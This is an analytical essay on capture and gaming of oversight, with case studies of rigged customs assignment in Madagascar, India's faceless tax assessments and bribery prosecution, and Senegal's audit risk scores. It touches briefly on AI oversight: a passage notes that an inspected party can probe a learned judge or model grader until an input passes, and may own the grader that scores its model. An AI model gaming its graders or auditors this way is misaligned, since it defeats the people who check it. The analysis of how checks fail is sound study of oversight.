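# Capture and gaming under human and automated oversight

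## What capture is and where a check can be bent

Oversight means finding out whether people, firms or machines meet a standard, and acting on the answer. A tax office audits returns, a city inspects kitchens, a laboratory measures car exhaust, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) tests a model before releasing it. Such checks can fail through honest error, but they can also fail because the overseer has come to serve the party under inspection, which scholars call capture, or because that party has fooled the check, which is called gaming. A common remedy is to replace people in part of the check with a sensor, a random draw, a computed score or a machine-learning model. Whether this solves the problem or only moves it elsewhere depends on which part of the check the machine takes over and who controls the machine.

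Capture here means any influence that leads an overseer to serve the party it oversees, such as a bribe, a fee, the hope of a job, dependence on the party's goodwill, or pressure. A health inspector who leaves mouse droppings out of a report after years of free meals at the restaurant has been captured. Gaming means changing the evidence a check relies on without changing what the check is meant to measure, and it doesn't require the overseer's help. A restaurant owner who learns the date of an inspection, scrubs the kitchen the night before, and lets the dirt return within a week has gamed an honest inspector. Surprise visits would prevent this kind of gaming, but they wouldn't address the influence of free meals.

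### From captured industries to captured inspectors

The best-known account of capture, economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), concerns whole industries. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He rejected the assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. Industries want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive because newcomers to the industry will claim a share of them, while barriers last longer. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had by then not allowed any new trunk line to start since the board's creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such rules because each of them loses too little to make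 studying the matter worthwhile, while the firms that gain have a strong incentive to supply a political party with money and votes.

Stigler therefore thought scolding regulators was useless. Economists had long denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads, but he argued that changing the commission would require different political support and a way to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

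Stigler's evidence for capture was weaker than his argument. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture" and that its data fit a public-interest explanation equally well. Stigler had found that American states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, and he took this as a sign of railroad influence, since trucks threatened the railroads mostly on short routes. But thinly populated states also have long hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. Allegations of capture often have this problem. Philip Wallach, reviewing a volume edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, reports the editors' complaint that most people who allege capture make no rigorous effort to show causation.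 Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, therefore use the word only when an outcome is against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. They extend the idea to private bodies that do a regulator's work, such as auditors.

Describing a single kitchen inspector takes a smaller model than describing an industry. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), which the economist Jean Tirole first wrote as a working paper in 1985, provides one with three parties. A principal wants to know something, a supervisor finds it out, and an agent does the work that the supervisor watches. In the restaurant case these are the city, the inspector and the owner. Tirole's own example is a factory where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer samples them and reports the number of faults to the firm.

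If the firm could see every payment between engineer and worker, it could get honest reports cheaply. It would pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the faults reported. Hidden payments undermine this arrangement, because a worker who would lose money from a bad report can share with the engineer whatever a good report saves. If the firm sees only that pieces arrive, the engineer will always understate the faults, so the reports carry no information and the firm would do better not to hire an engineer. The engineer regains some value once the firm can observe a second outcome that tracks true quality, because it can then make the engineer's pay depend on that outcome.

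A secret bargain need not involve money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told management little. Tirole also predicted from his model that organisations would defend themselves in two ways. They would keep some relationships short, because long acquaintance helps people enforce secret bargains, and they would run on impersonal rules that leave the middle of the hierarchy little to decide. Random assignment of officials and automated inspection both descend from the idea of impersonal rules, and random assignment also helps keep relationships short.

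### Six steps, six kinds of discretion

Discretion is an overseer's freedom to choose whom to check, what to record or how to judge it. Any check has six steps, and someone has discretion at each, though not always the inspector.

| Step | In a restaurant inspection | Discretion at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The city sets the highest temperature it will allow in a refrigerator | Where to put the limit, and whom to exempt |
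| Choosing whom to check | An office picks this week's restaurants | Whom to pick, skip or warn in advance |
| Measuring | The inspector takes a reading | Where and when to place the thermometer, and what to write down |
| Judging | The inspector decides whether one degree over the limit, on a hot day, is a violation | How to read the rule and weigh excuses |
| Imposing the consequence | The office fines the owner or closes the kitchen | Whether to waive, reduce or delay |
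| Paying and maintaining | The city funds the staff and calibrates the thermometers | What to fund, repair, replace or switch off |

Discretion has legitimate uses, since no rule can anticipate every kitchen. An owner who cannot pay to bend one step of the check can try another. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to distinguish supervisors who take money to misstate a result from those who take money to stop looking. Both kinds of collusion occur in New Delhi's driving-licence offices. *Corruption in State Administration* (Søreide and Rose-Ackerman, 2017) describes a field experiment there by Bertrand and colleagues, in which many applicants who offered bribes never had to take a driving test, while examiners often failed applicants who refused to pay, whatever their skill. The table's top and bottom rows are further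 from the inspector and easier to overlook. Wei and colleagues include weak rules and under-resourced agencies among the possible results of capture, as well as failures to enforce.

Automation changes who has latitude, especially in the last row. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and argue that control depends on who holds the information. A city that buys an automated inspection system keeps the right to decide, but much of the effective control may pass to the operator, meaning whoever runs, maintains or configures the system or can switch it off, particularly if nobody at city hall understands the settings.

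### When a corrupt deal pays

Two parties will gain by arranging a false report when

G > p(F₁ + F₂) + k

where G is what the false report is worth to the two of them together, p is the chance of detection, F₁ and F₂ are the penalties each would suffer, and k is the cost of arranging the deal. The core of this condition comes from Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*. In their version G is the fine that the offender avoids, minus any reward the inspector gives up by staying silent. They have no k, because they assume that every deal that benefits both sides goes ahead. They concede, though, that deals can founder: an inspector who has pocketed a bribe can come back for another, and either side may misjudge what the other would accept. The term k stands for such obstacles, and for the effort of finding a willing partner.

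In an example with invented figures, an inspector finds a warm refrigerator. A truthful report would cost the owner a $2,000 fine, so G is $2,000. A deal to hide the problem costs $100 to arrange and has a 5 percent chance of being detected, in which case the owner would pay $5,000 and the inspector would lose a job worth $20,000. The right-hand side is then 0.05 × $25,000 + $100, or $1,350, which leaves $650 for the two to divide. The deal stops paying once the chance of detection passes 7.6 percent.

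The city could instead give inspectors a $700 reward for each violation they report. That cuts G to $1,300 and prevents the deal at the old detection rate. But an inspector who earns money from violations has a reason to invent them, or to threaten to, a problem Polinsky and Shavell analyze at length. Raising p costs money too. Rose-Ackerman and Palifka (2016), in *Using the Criminal Law to Deter Bribery and Extortion*, mention an audit of Canadian senators' expenses that cost 24 million Canadian dollars and found 840,000 in questionable claims, though they add that such an audit may also deter later abuse.

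Now suppose the city replaces its inspectors with temperature sensors, and one technician, the operator, maintains the software that turns readings into reports. A restaurant chain pays the operator to have the software subtract two degrees from every reading in its kitchens, which leads to 10,000 false reports. Each saves the chain $2,000, so G is $20 million. Assume this deal is much harder to arrange than one with an inspector, so that k is $50,000. If the chance of detection and the penalties are unchanged, the right-hand side is $51,250. Buying the same 10,000 reports from inspectors one at a time would have had an expected cost of $13.5 million.

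For n reports worth g each, the left side of the condition is n × g. It grows with every report, but the right side grows with it only if the city arranges that. With detection still at 5 percent, the penalties would have to total $399 million to stop the deal. Polinsky and Shavell cap each fine at the wealth of the person who pays it. If that cap meant the chain and the operator could lose at most $30 million between them, detection would have to rise to 66.5 percent.

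Scale does give the city one advantage, because a software change affects every report in the same way. If the city sends someone with a thermometer to a random one in a hundred of the refrigerators, that person will almost certainly find at least one of the 10,000 false readings, provided they answer to neither the chain nor the operator. Under the old penalties, even certain detection would not be enough, since $25,000 is far less than the $20 million in avoided fines. But if the chain must also pay those fines when it is caught, the penalties rise to $20,025,000, and the deal fails as long as the chance of detection stays above about 99.6 percent.

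A penalty that rises with the size of the bribe would not have the same effect. The operator in this example risks an expected loss of only $1,000, so he or she might sell $20 million worth of false reports for a few thousand. Dahan Katz and Libson (2024) argue more generally that the punishment for taking a bribe should fall as the bribe grows, because an official who sells cheaply can be expected to do more harm.

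### Sensors, scores and learned judges

Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, use the title term to mean sustained, intentional attempts to influence behaviour or manage risk through algorithmic decisions. The term covers machines that people would cheat in very different ways, so it helps to sort them by the tasks they take over from a person.

Sensors and random draws follow a fixed procedure rather than one learned from data. A random draw prevents officials from choosing their own cases, and Madagascar and India have used computer draws to assign tax officials. A sensor prevents inspectors from choosing what to write down. Sensors and electronic readers take the measurements in garage emissions checks, in the laboratory test that Volkswagen's software detected, and in the air pollution monitors of Chinese cities. People can cheat a sensor by altering its settings or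 the air or object in front of it. Cheating a draw requires influencing the person who runs it or the official it picks.

A risk score is a number, computed from data, that ranks cases by how likely they are to contain a violation. Inspectors use it to choose which cases to check, and the formula may be a simple weighted sum or a machine-learning model. Senegal has used an algorithm to select firms for tax audits and has also used computation to value property. Scores depend on data that the inspected party often supplies, so a firm that knows what raises its score can change what it reports to keep the score low.

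Machine-learned judges automate the judgement itself. Their developers fit a model to examples of past judgements instead of writing out a standard, and nobody can read the resulting standard off the code. Online platforms use machine-learned classifiers to moderate content, alongside databases that only match new files against known ones. AI developers use model graders, which are AI models that score the output or behaviour of other models, and have begun to use AI auditors, which are agents that investigate a system or its records and report findings. An inspected party can try many inputs on a learned judge, or on a copy of it, until one gets through. The party that trains a model may also own the model grader that scores it.

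### Telling removal from displacement

Displacement occurs when someone blocks capture or gaming at one point and it reappears at another. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman warn that civil servants often adapt their corruption to the form of oversight. They cite Sequeira's study of goods crossing borders, in which a change in tariff levels reduced corruption but also led to other forms of tariff evasion. They also show that counting bribes can mislead, because tighter controls may lead to fewer but larger bribes, so that the officials who stay corrupt earn more than before.

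Reported results alone cannot distinguish removal from displacement, because the reports themselves are in doubt. The test needs an independent measure of the same thing, one that neither the inspected party nor the operator controls. Suppose a university team makes unannounced visits to measure the temperature of a random sample of refrigerators, before the city installs its sensors and twice afterwards. The figures, again invented, are the shares of refrigerators that are too warm.

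| | Before sensors | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reports | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Independent sample | 40% | 36% | 34% |
| Gap | 30 points | 6 points | 18 points |

After the first six months, the share of kitchens officially reported as too warm fell from 30 percent to 16, but the independent sample shows an improvement of only two points. The sensors at first closed 24 points of the gap between report and reality, and 12 of those points later reopened. The share undone is the reopened part divided by the part that had closed, which is 12/24, or one half. The six points that the sensors never closed are not included in either number.

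A gap can reopen because old sensors drift as well as because someone cheats. A comparison with cities that bought the same sensors but attached no fines to the readings would help distinguish the two, because drift should appear in both places and gaming mainly where money is at stake. It also matters that the team compares refrigerators individually as well as in total. Where inspectors or operators extort money by threatening false violations, some good kitchens will fail while bad ones pass, and the two errors can cancel out in the averages.

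The most awkward case is when capture shifts to the writing of the rule. If the restaurants persuade the city to raise the permitted temperature by three degrees, official reports and the independent sample will agree almost perfectly, even though the food is warmer. The independent measure therefore has to keep the old limit or, better, count something the limit was meant to prevent, such as cases of food poisoning.

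## Random assignment of tax officials in Madagascar and India

A bribe to a tax official is worth paying only if that official handles the case. A trader who can choose the official, or who meets the same one every month, can agree on terms once and reuse them. Tax and customs agencies try to break up these arrangements by having a computer assign cases at random. The trader then can't know beforehand whom to bribe, and may get an official who refuses the money or reports the offer. Random assignment affects the collusion condition by making a deal harder to arrange, but the official who receives the case still chooses how closely to inspect it and what to record.

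More than 100 customs agencies use ASYCUDA, a clearance system developed by the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development. By default, it assigns import declarations at random, taking workload into account. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) used records of individual declarations from 2015 to 2018 to test whether assignment was random in practice at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port.

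### Sixteen inspectors and their brokers

Customs collected 48 percent of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, most of it in Toamasina, where about 16 inspectors worked in an average year. Each oversaw about $17 million in taxes a year and earned a salary of roughly $11,000, which was 21 times the country's output per person. Inspectors also kept 5 to 20 percent of the fines they issued, so the administration was already paying them to report violations. But when the researchers surveyed inspectors nationwide in 2017, only 6 percent said customs punished unethical conduct, and only 23 percent believed their colleagues acted with integrity.

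Inspectors deal mostly with brokers, the licensed agents who file declarations for importers. In a typical half-year, 46 brokers of any size were active in Toamasina, and each filed about 173 declarations. Many brokers had worked in customs or had hired people who had, and brokers and inspectors socialised with each other in the small town. Some brokers charged importers a fixed sum per container with the tax included, so they kept any tax they avoided as profit.

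A broker registers a declaration in ASYCUDA. GasyNet, an outside company that does risk analysis for customs, gives the declaration a risk score from 1 to 9. ASYCUDA meanwhile assigns it to the logged-in inspector with the fewest declarations waiting. That inspector checks the papers or the cargo, corrects the declared value if necessary and sets the tax. The port manager can move a declaration to another inspector, for example when someone is ill, and did so in 6 percent of cases.

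The assignment is not strictly random, because inspectors who work faster finish sooner and receive more declarations. But the broker's identity should not affect which inspector gets a declaration, and the researchers based their test on this.

### Pairs that meet too often

The most direct check would have been to look up, for each declaration, which inspector had the shortest queue when it arrived. The system in Madagascar kept no log of who was connected at what time, so the researchers compared shares instead. Their measure of excess interaction between an inspector and a broker in a given half-year is

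E = x/n − p

where n is the number of declarations the broker registered, x is the number of those that went to the inspector, and p is the inspector's share of all declarations in the port.

Suppose, with invented counts, that an inspector handles 640 of the port's 8,000 declarations in one half-year, so that p is 8 percent. Three of the brokers she deals with look like this:

| Broker | Declarations registered | Expected to reach her | Actually reached her | Excess interaction |
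|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 16 | 46 | 15 points |
| Y | 200 | 16 | 19 | 1.5 points |
| Z | 1,000 | 80 | 85 | 0.5 points |

She received more declarations from broker Z than from either of the others, but only because Z is large. Broker X is suspicious because she received 46 of X's declarations. If each had had an 8 percent chance of reaching her, she would have had less than a 1 percent chance of receiving more than 26.

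Chalendard and colleagues made this test stricter because an inspector's true share can only be estimated. They drew 1,000 plausible sets of shares for the inspectors and simulated the assignment 10,000 times for each set. They flagged a pair only if the real count was improbably high under at least 99 percent of the sets.

From January 2015 to mid-November 2017, 10.3 percent of declarations belonged to flagged pairs. A second method, which allowed for inspectors' working days and the kinds of goods, gave 10.1 percent. The researchers also ran the test on two groups of imports where nobody had much reason to choose an inspector. Flagged pairs accounted for no declarations of goods that owed no tax, and for 1 percent of declarations of goods from trusted firms that customs did not inspect.

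The test flags pairs of brokers and inspectors rather than individual declarations, so the 10 percent figure includes some declarations that were assigned honestly. In the invented example, about 16 of broker X's 46 declarations would have reached the inspector anyway, and nobody can tell which. The test also misses any bribe that a broker offers after a fair assignment. It would have found nothing if the port manager had run a cartel that included every inspector, because it would not have mattered which inspector got which file.

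### From odd pairings to corruption

Improbable pairings can be innocent, so the researchers also examined what was in the declarations and how inspectors treated them. For every 10 points of excess interaction, the risk score was half a point higher on its nine-point scale, and the declared price was 5.9 percent lower relative to the usual price of the same goods. Although these are reasons for closer scrutiny, inspectors cleared such declarations about 20 percent faster, or some four hours sooner. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of recorded fraud of 8 percent.

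The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the number of past dealings between inspector and broker and for the inspector's monthly workload, and when they dropped declarations filed at night or on weekends. These checks tested whether harmless causes could explain part of the pattern, such as an inspector trusting a broker she knows well or rushing when colleagues are absent. The researchers also compared the prices each inspector accepted within the same narrow class of product, in case IT staff had sent difficult goods to honest inspectors who didn't understand them. Files from favoured brokers still came in with lower prices, and inspectors corrected those prices less.

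ASYCUDA's initial assignments, before the port manager changed any, were already almost as skewed as the final ones, which points to rigging in the IT department. The manager's few reassignments made the skew worse. An outside auditor of the computer system found that staff were using the administrator account several times a day. That account can override basic settings and is normally used a few times a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who would ordinarily have no reason to receive visitors. When the researchers showed the port manager their first results, he acknowledged that manipulation of the assignments was common.

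Chalendard and colleagues had no direct evidence of bribes, but they infer that brokers paid IT staff, the port manager or both to get a particular inspector, and that the inspector took a share of the tax saved. They can't tell who started the scheme, how the participants divided the money, or whether importers knew about it. Importers who used more than one broker tended to send their riskiest goods to the brokers most involved, but they may just have chosen those brokers for their price. The inference is still strong, because an innocent account would have to explain why the software matched certain brokers and inspectors unusually often, why those pairs handled the most lucrative cargo, and why inspectors were lenient with it.

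### Why the worst inspectors looked best

Customs records did not show what the goods were really worth, so the researchers estimated the lost revenue using the prices that exporting countries had reported to the United Nations and, where they could, container weights from the terminal company's own scale. These sources are close to an independent measure, though an exporter could still have issued a false invoice to help a customer in Madagascar. The researchers estimated that customs would have collected 26 percent more from the flagged declarations, or about $3,000 more per declaration, if inspectors had treated them like any others. The loss was about 3 percent of the port's tax revenue. The estimate excludes evasion unrelated to rigged assignment, so the total loss was probably higher.

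In a typical half-year, the top inspector was responsible for about a third of the losses and the top two for 55 percent, while five brokers accounted for over 70 percent. Inspectors who had just arrived in the port took part less than established ones, as Tirole's argument for keeping relationships short would predict.

The officials responsible for the biggest losses were hard to spot because they tended to collect more tax per declaration than their colleagues. A large bribe requires a large tax bill, so brokers steered their most valuable cargo to the inspectors they colluded with. About half of the flagged declarations could have yielded more than $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of the rest.

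In a hypothetical example, the tax due is $30,000 on a large declaration and $4,000 on a small one. An honest inspector handles 100 declarations, of which 25 are large, and collects everything due, for an average of $10,500. A corrupt inspector handles 100, of which 50 are large. She collects only $22,000 in tax on each large one and the full amount on the rest, for an average of $13,000. Her higher average makes her look like the better employee, even though she has cost the state $400,000.

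Customs also paid bonuses of up to $1,000 a quarter to inspectors who ranked highest on speed, fraud detection and revenue. Rigged assignment tended to improve an inspector's standing on speed and revenue, so some participants may also have earned bonuses from the scheme. But when the comparison is limited to declarations with a high potential yield, the inspectors with the most excess interaction collected substantially less than the others.

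### The draw moves outside the port

After seeing a preliminary version of the study, the director general of customs ordered internal audits, punished several inspectors or pressed them to retire, and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 he also took the job of assigning inspectors away from customs. From then on, ASYCUDA notified GasyNet whenever a broker registered a declaration, and GasyNet's own software picked an inspector at random.

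Excess interaction, which had been rising, fell almost to zero but came back about four months later. IT staff at customs had found that they could temporarily switch off the automatic notification. GasyNet never learned of declarations that arrived while it was off, and customs assigned them itself. Of the 17,736 declarations that brokers registered in the year after the change, 1,275 (7.2 percent) bypassed the outside draw.

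The draw itself remained sound. Among the declarations that GasyNet did assign, there was hardly any excess interaction, except for a period when inspectors' strikes left fewer people to share the work. The little there was had no connection with risky goods or lenient treatment. People who wanted to choose an inspector did not need to corrupt GasyNet or break into its software, because customs still controlled the flow of cases to it.

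Switching off the notification diverted every declaration that arrived in the interval, including those of brokers who had no part in any deal. That probably explains why only 36 percent of the withheld declarations belonged to flagged pairs. The declarations that did belong to flagged pairs went disproportionately to inspectors with whom the same brokers had dealt too often before the reform, and inspectors gave them the same fast and lenient treatment. A technical fault that stopped the notifications would not have restored these old partnerships.

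The withheld declarations in flagged pairs would have brought in about $11,200 more each if inspectors had treated them normally. The corresponding figure before the reform was about $3,000. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman warn that tighter controls can lead to fewer but larger corrupt deals, and that may have happened here. However, part of the difference comes from the measurement, because the earlier group included many honest declarations that lowered its average, and withholding helps to filter those out.

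Over the whole year, the port lost about 2.6 percent of its tax revenue to the new method, compared with 3 percent under the old one. These rough estimates suggest that the reform recovered little money in its first year, even though the bypass took four months to appear and affected fewer declarations. Tax per declaration rose in the first months and then fell back. It is unclear how much of the initial gain came from the outside draw, because the punishments and the suspension happened at about the same time and may have frightened people for a while.

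GasyNet identified the missing declarations by comparing its own list with the list of goods that had cleared customs. This simple comparison works because importers must clear their goods to get them, whatever the IT department does beforehand. Still, the bypass came to light only in late November 2018, about eight months after excess interaction resurfaced. Customs then improved its computer infrastructure, and the outside draw became standard practice. Chalendard and colleagues credit the infrastructure improvements with eventually ending the manipulation.

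### India's faceless assessments

Random assignment in Toamasina also had a weakness that the study could not measure. Once the computer had picked an inspector, the broker knew who it was and could make an offer. India's income tax department has tried to deal with this problem by concealing the identity of the randomly assigned official. According to the Ministry of Finance's *VRS by IRS/Income Tax (Group-A) Officers* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question, the government introduced assessments by unnamed officers in September 2019, widened the scheme in August 2020, and put it into the Income-tax Act from April 2021.

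The Income Tax Department's *Faceless Assessment* sets out the full procedure, which runs through a National Faceless Assessment Centre. Once the department has selected a return for scrutiny, the centre assigns it to an assessment unit through an "automated allocation system". The unit can ask for help from a verification unit, which examines accounts and witnesses, or from a technical unit, which advises on matters such as the value of property. The system allocates those requests too. The assessment unit then proposes a figure for the taxpayer's income. The centre may send the proposal to a separate review unit, but the assessment unit can reject the reviewers' changes if it records its reasons. All messages pass through the centre electronically, with limited exceptions for verification work. Taxpayers who want a hearing get one by video.

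New India Samachar (2024), a government magazine, reports that officials had completed 676,000 faceless assessments and 257,000 faceless appeals by the end of March 2024. They completed 274,000 of the assessments in the final twelve months. The magazine also claims that random allocation across the country eliminates the risk of identification, influence and pressure.

The scheme's own rules leave openings for gaming. They exclude international tax cases and those of the department's "central charges", which deal with taxpayers whom officials have searched or surveyed. *Faceless Assessments* (2026), the Income Tax Department's guide for taxpayers, explains that an order of August 2024 lets verification units work outside the electronic channel when a taxpayer has no digital footprint or doesn't answer, or when someone has to inspect premises in person. The head of the centre can also move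 any case to the local officer at any stage, with the approval of the national tax board. Toamasina's port manager used a similar power, with fewer safeguards, to make skewed assignments worse.

Officers outside the centre also choose whose old returns to reopen. Indian high courts had disagreed about who could do this, and a summary of the 2026 Finance Bill by the tax website TaxGuru describes a clause that would settle the question in favour of those officers, retroactively to 2021. A local official therefore decides whether to reopen a case before it is randomly assigned.

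### How much of this is AI

The 1961 act, under which the scheme began, defines the allocation system as an algorithm for randomised allocation that uses "suitable technological tools, including artificial intelligence and machine learning", to make the best use of resources. But a random draw needs no machine learning, and randomising cases conflicts with making the best use of resources. A model that learned to send certain cases to the units best at handling them would make the allocation more efficient but also easier to predict. The act doesn't specify what such a model would learn from or how far it could depart from an even draw.

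A second definition covers an "automated examination tool", which would apply a standard check to draft orders "with a view to reduce the scope of discretion". This is the more ambitious idea, since it would automate part of the judgement. An earlier wording of the law, which the Income Tax Department also publishes, required the centre to examine draft orders in line with a risk strategy, including with this tool. The later text still defines the tool but no longer gives it a function. The department's 2026 guide nevertheless describes it as a working step, so it is unclear whether officials use it. The wording of the law also can't establish that anyone ever built it with machine learning.

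A new statute has since replaced the 1961 act for current purposes. Its section on the scheme, in the Income Tax Department's *Faceless Assessment* (2026), does not mention AI or an automated draw and leaves the procedure to rules. The tax board made those rules, which took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the Income Tax Department's *Income-tax Rules, 2026* (2026). The Income Tax Department's *Procedure for faceless assessment, reassessment or recomputation under section 273(1)* shows that they keep the "automated allocation system". The 1961 act itself required the use of this system, but the requirement now rests on rules written by the body that supervises the officials.

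### The 2025 prosecution

In February 2025 the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigative agency, registered a case accusing nine people of conspiring to sabotage the scheme. They included a deputy commissioner of income tax, two department inspectors and several chartered accountants. All the claims below about their conduct are allegations. ThePrint's *Faceless assessment 'scam'* gives the most detailed account of the complaint.

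According to the tax department, the deputy commissioner sent a middleman lists of large pending cases, with the sums at stake and the assigned officers. The middleman, a chartered accountant in some official accounts and someone posing as one in others, passed the lists to accountants in different regions. These accountants told taxpayers awaiting large refunds that they could be paid sooner, and told those under assessment that someone could put them in touch with the officer and get the case settled quickly. According to a CBI statement in Deccan Herald's *CBI arrests deputy commissioner of IT department, CA for 'sabotaging' faceless assessment*, the pair collected bribes for this inside information, which included the issues under scrutiny in each case.

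If the account is right, the computer could have assigned every case fairly while insiders sold the results of the draw. ThePrint places the deputy commissioner in one of Delhi's "central circles", which are exempt from the scheme. The alleged leak would then have come from someone who took no part in the anonymous assessments but could still obtain information about them. Hiding an officer's name from the public offers little protection if many colleagues can look it up.

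The allegations that names were sold do not establish that the sellers could influence the results. Press accounts of the case do not identify an assessing officer who changed an order in return for money, though some may have done so. A middleman with a list of pending cases could also promise everyone on it a good outcome, take credit whenever an honest officer ruled for the taxpayer, and keep the money. The taxpayer can't see how the decision was made, and so couldn't tell whether the officer had been bribed.

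The case began after a representative of a cooperative in Gujarat turned down an offer in March 2023. A caller on WhatsApp had promised him a favourable result in a pending case. Shortly after he refused, the cooperative received a formal notice to justify its position, which may have been retaliation or the next routine step. He complained to the department that same month. Investigators traced the caller's number to the middleman's driver, and in October 2024 the department searched premises linked to the middleman. During its inquiry it found what it says are WhatsApp exchanges between the middleman and the deputy commissioner, whom it suspended the following month.

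The CBI arrested both men on 25 April 2025. The agency requested seven days' custody and a court granted three, according to The Week's *Delhi court sends I-T Dept officer CA to 3-day custody*. The officer's lawyer objected that investigators had never called the officer for questioning and that he was in no position to interfere with evidence because he was already suspended. On 29 April the court extended both men's custody by two days, according to Tax Management India's *Faceless I-T scheme* (2025). There appears to be no public record yet of any later step, such as a charge sheet, trial or verdict.

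Even a conviction would not show whether the scheme had made corruption more or less common. One case among several hundred thousand assessments is almost no guide to how many others went undetected, and there is no comparable count of bribes from before 2019. If a middleman has to telephone strangers, it could mean that hiding the officers broke up the old local arrangements and forced bribery into riskier channels, but it could equally mean that a trade once confined to each city now has a national market. Phone records and chat messages also make this kind of dealing easier to prove than a conversation in a tax office, so prosecutions could rise while bribery fell.

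The method from Toamasina could fill part of the gap. Researchers could detect a rigged draw by checking whether some accountants' clients reach the same assessment units more often than chance would predict. This check would not reveal leaked names, because a leak leaves the assignments random. To detect leaks, they would have to check whether certain accountants' clients get smaller tax bills or faster refunds than similar taxpayers, ideally with a second team reassessing a random sample of the cases.

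Either test requires the tax department's data, which outsiders may find hard to get. Madagascar's customs management gave the researchers access to its records. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, or CAG (2026), asked the tax board in November 2022 for assessment data to plan an audit of how officials tax unexplained income, but did not receive them until January 2025. That was not an audit of the faceless scheme, and there appears to be no published official audit of the scheme or independent study of its effect on bribery.

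## Tax audits and property values set by algorithm in Senegal

A random draw stops officials and taxpayers from choosing each other, but it also makes no use of what officials know about which cases deserve attention. A risk score limits officials' choice by sending them to the taxpayers whose figures look most suspicious. Senegal's tax administration and researchers tested such a score on audits of firms, and later tested algorithms that value buildings for the property tax. Inspectors outperformed the audit score, but the property algorithms were far more accurate than the officials they replaced.

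The argument for discretion is that inspectors know things no database contains. Someone who has audited builders for ten years may recognise a sham supplier by its address. But an inspector who chooses which firms to audit can leave one off the list for money, or threaten an honest one with an audit. In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the public registration of the audit experiment, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) acknowledged that inspectors' private information could be valuable but said that relying on it "opens the door to discrimination". When an inspector passes over a firm with odd-looking accounts, the audit list alone can't show whether he knew the accounts were fine or the firm paid him.

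### How the audit score worked

Before 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors and their managers chose all the firms to audit, without a formula. They proposed firms for full audits, in which a team visits the premises, and a committee in the director general's office approved most of the proposals. They had no particular guidelines for choosing firms for desk audits, which one inspector does from the office. From 2018 on, about half of the audit programme in the participating tax offices was selected using a risk score.

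Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, describe how they built the score. They merged firms' tax returns with customs records, government payments to suppliers and, in recent years, reports from trading partners. From these they computed two kinds of indicator. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's return and someone else's records, as when a firm declares sales of 200 million CFA francs but customs recorded 300 million in imports. An anomaly is a departure from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. In its last version the score had four discrepancies and six anomalies, which it combined as

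R = Σₜ aₜ Σₖ wₖvₖₜ

where vₖₜ is a value for indicator k in year t that rises with the size of the irregularity, wₖ is the indicator's weight, and aₜ is the weight of the year. The sum covers four years, and recent years count slightly more. The researchers set the weights by judgement and gave discrepancies more, since a low margin may only mean a bad year. They avoided machine learning because they wanted inspectors to understand the result and because the administration had few digital records of past audits.

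In the first year's programme, only 33 of the nearly 800 firms on the desk-audit lists were chosen by both the risk score and the inspectors. Slides by EDI (2018), the research programme that helped fund the study, show that the firms chosen by the score had an average risk score of 95, while the inspectors' choices averaged 33, not far above the 25 for firms drawn at random. Either the inspectors had better information than the score used, or they chose firms for other reasons.

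### The audits that nobody opened

The score decided only which firms went on the list. Inspectors still had to open each file, look for evasion and write down what they found. They knew which cases were their own, because the spreadsheets marked the others as "New methods". The researchers put each inspector's desk audits in random order but couldn't enforce that order, although the director general signed an instruction to follow it. The experiment didn't change inspectors' pay or career incentives, and the law ruled out changing the financial ones, so they had no new reward for finishing the algorithm's cases. Inspectors had carried out only part of the 2019 programme by the end of that year, so an untouched file would not have stood out.

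Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected by the algorithm than audits they selected themselves. The algorithm-selected audits also detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The evasion figure has changed several times. Preliminary results from 2022 showed no significant difference between the two methods in the amounts detected, and Brockmeyer (2024), in the seminar abstract *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, still reported similar amounts. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, put the shortfall at 89 percent and the difference in completed audits at 18 points. The abstract with the lower figure does not explain the revision. Reyes Retana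 and Smith (2026) checked the paper for the World Bank and reproduced all of its main results from the confidential data. This makes a computing error unlikely, but they didn't test whether other reasonable ways of handling the data would change the result. The finding that inspectors neglected the algorithm's cases is more secure because it appears in every version.

Inspectors' neglect of the algorithm's cases could account for some of the missing evasion. The abstract doesn't say whether the 47 percent shortfall is averaged over all planned audits or only completed ones. If it covers all of them, and inspectors completed, say, 60 percent of their own cases and 43 percent of the algorithm's, the algorithm's half would have turned up 28 percent less evasion even if each completed audit had found the same amount. The rest of the shortfall would have to come from completed audits finding less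 evasion in the algorithm's cases.

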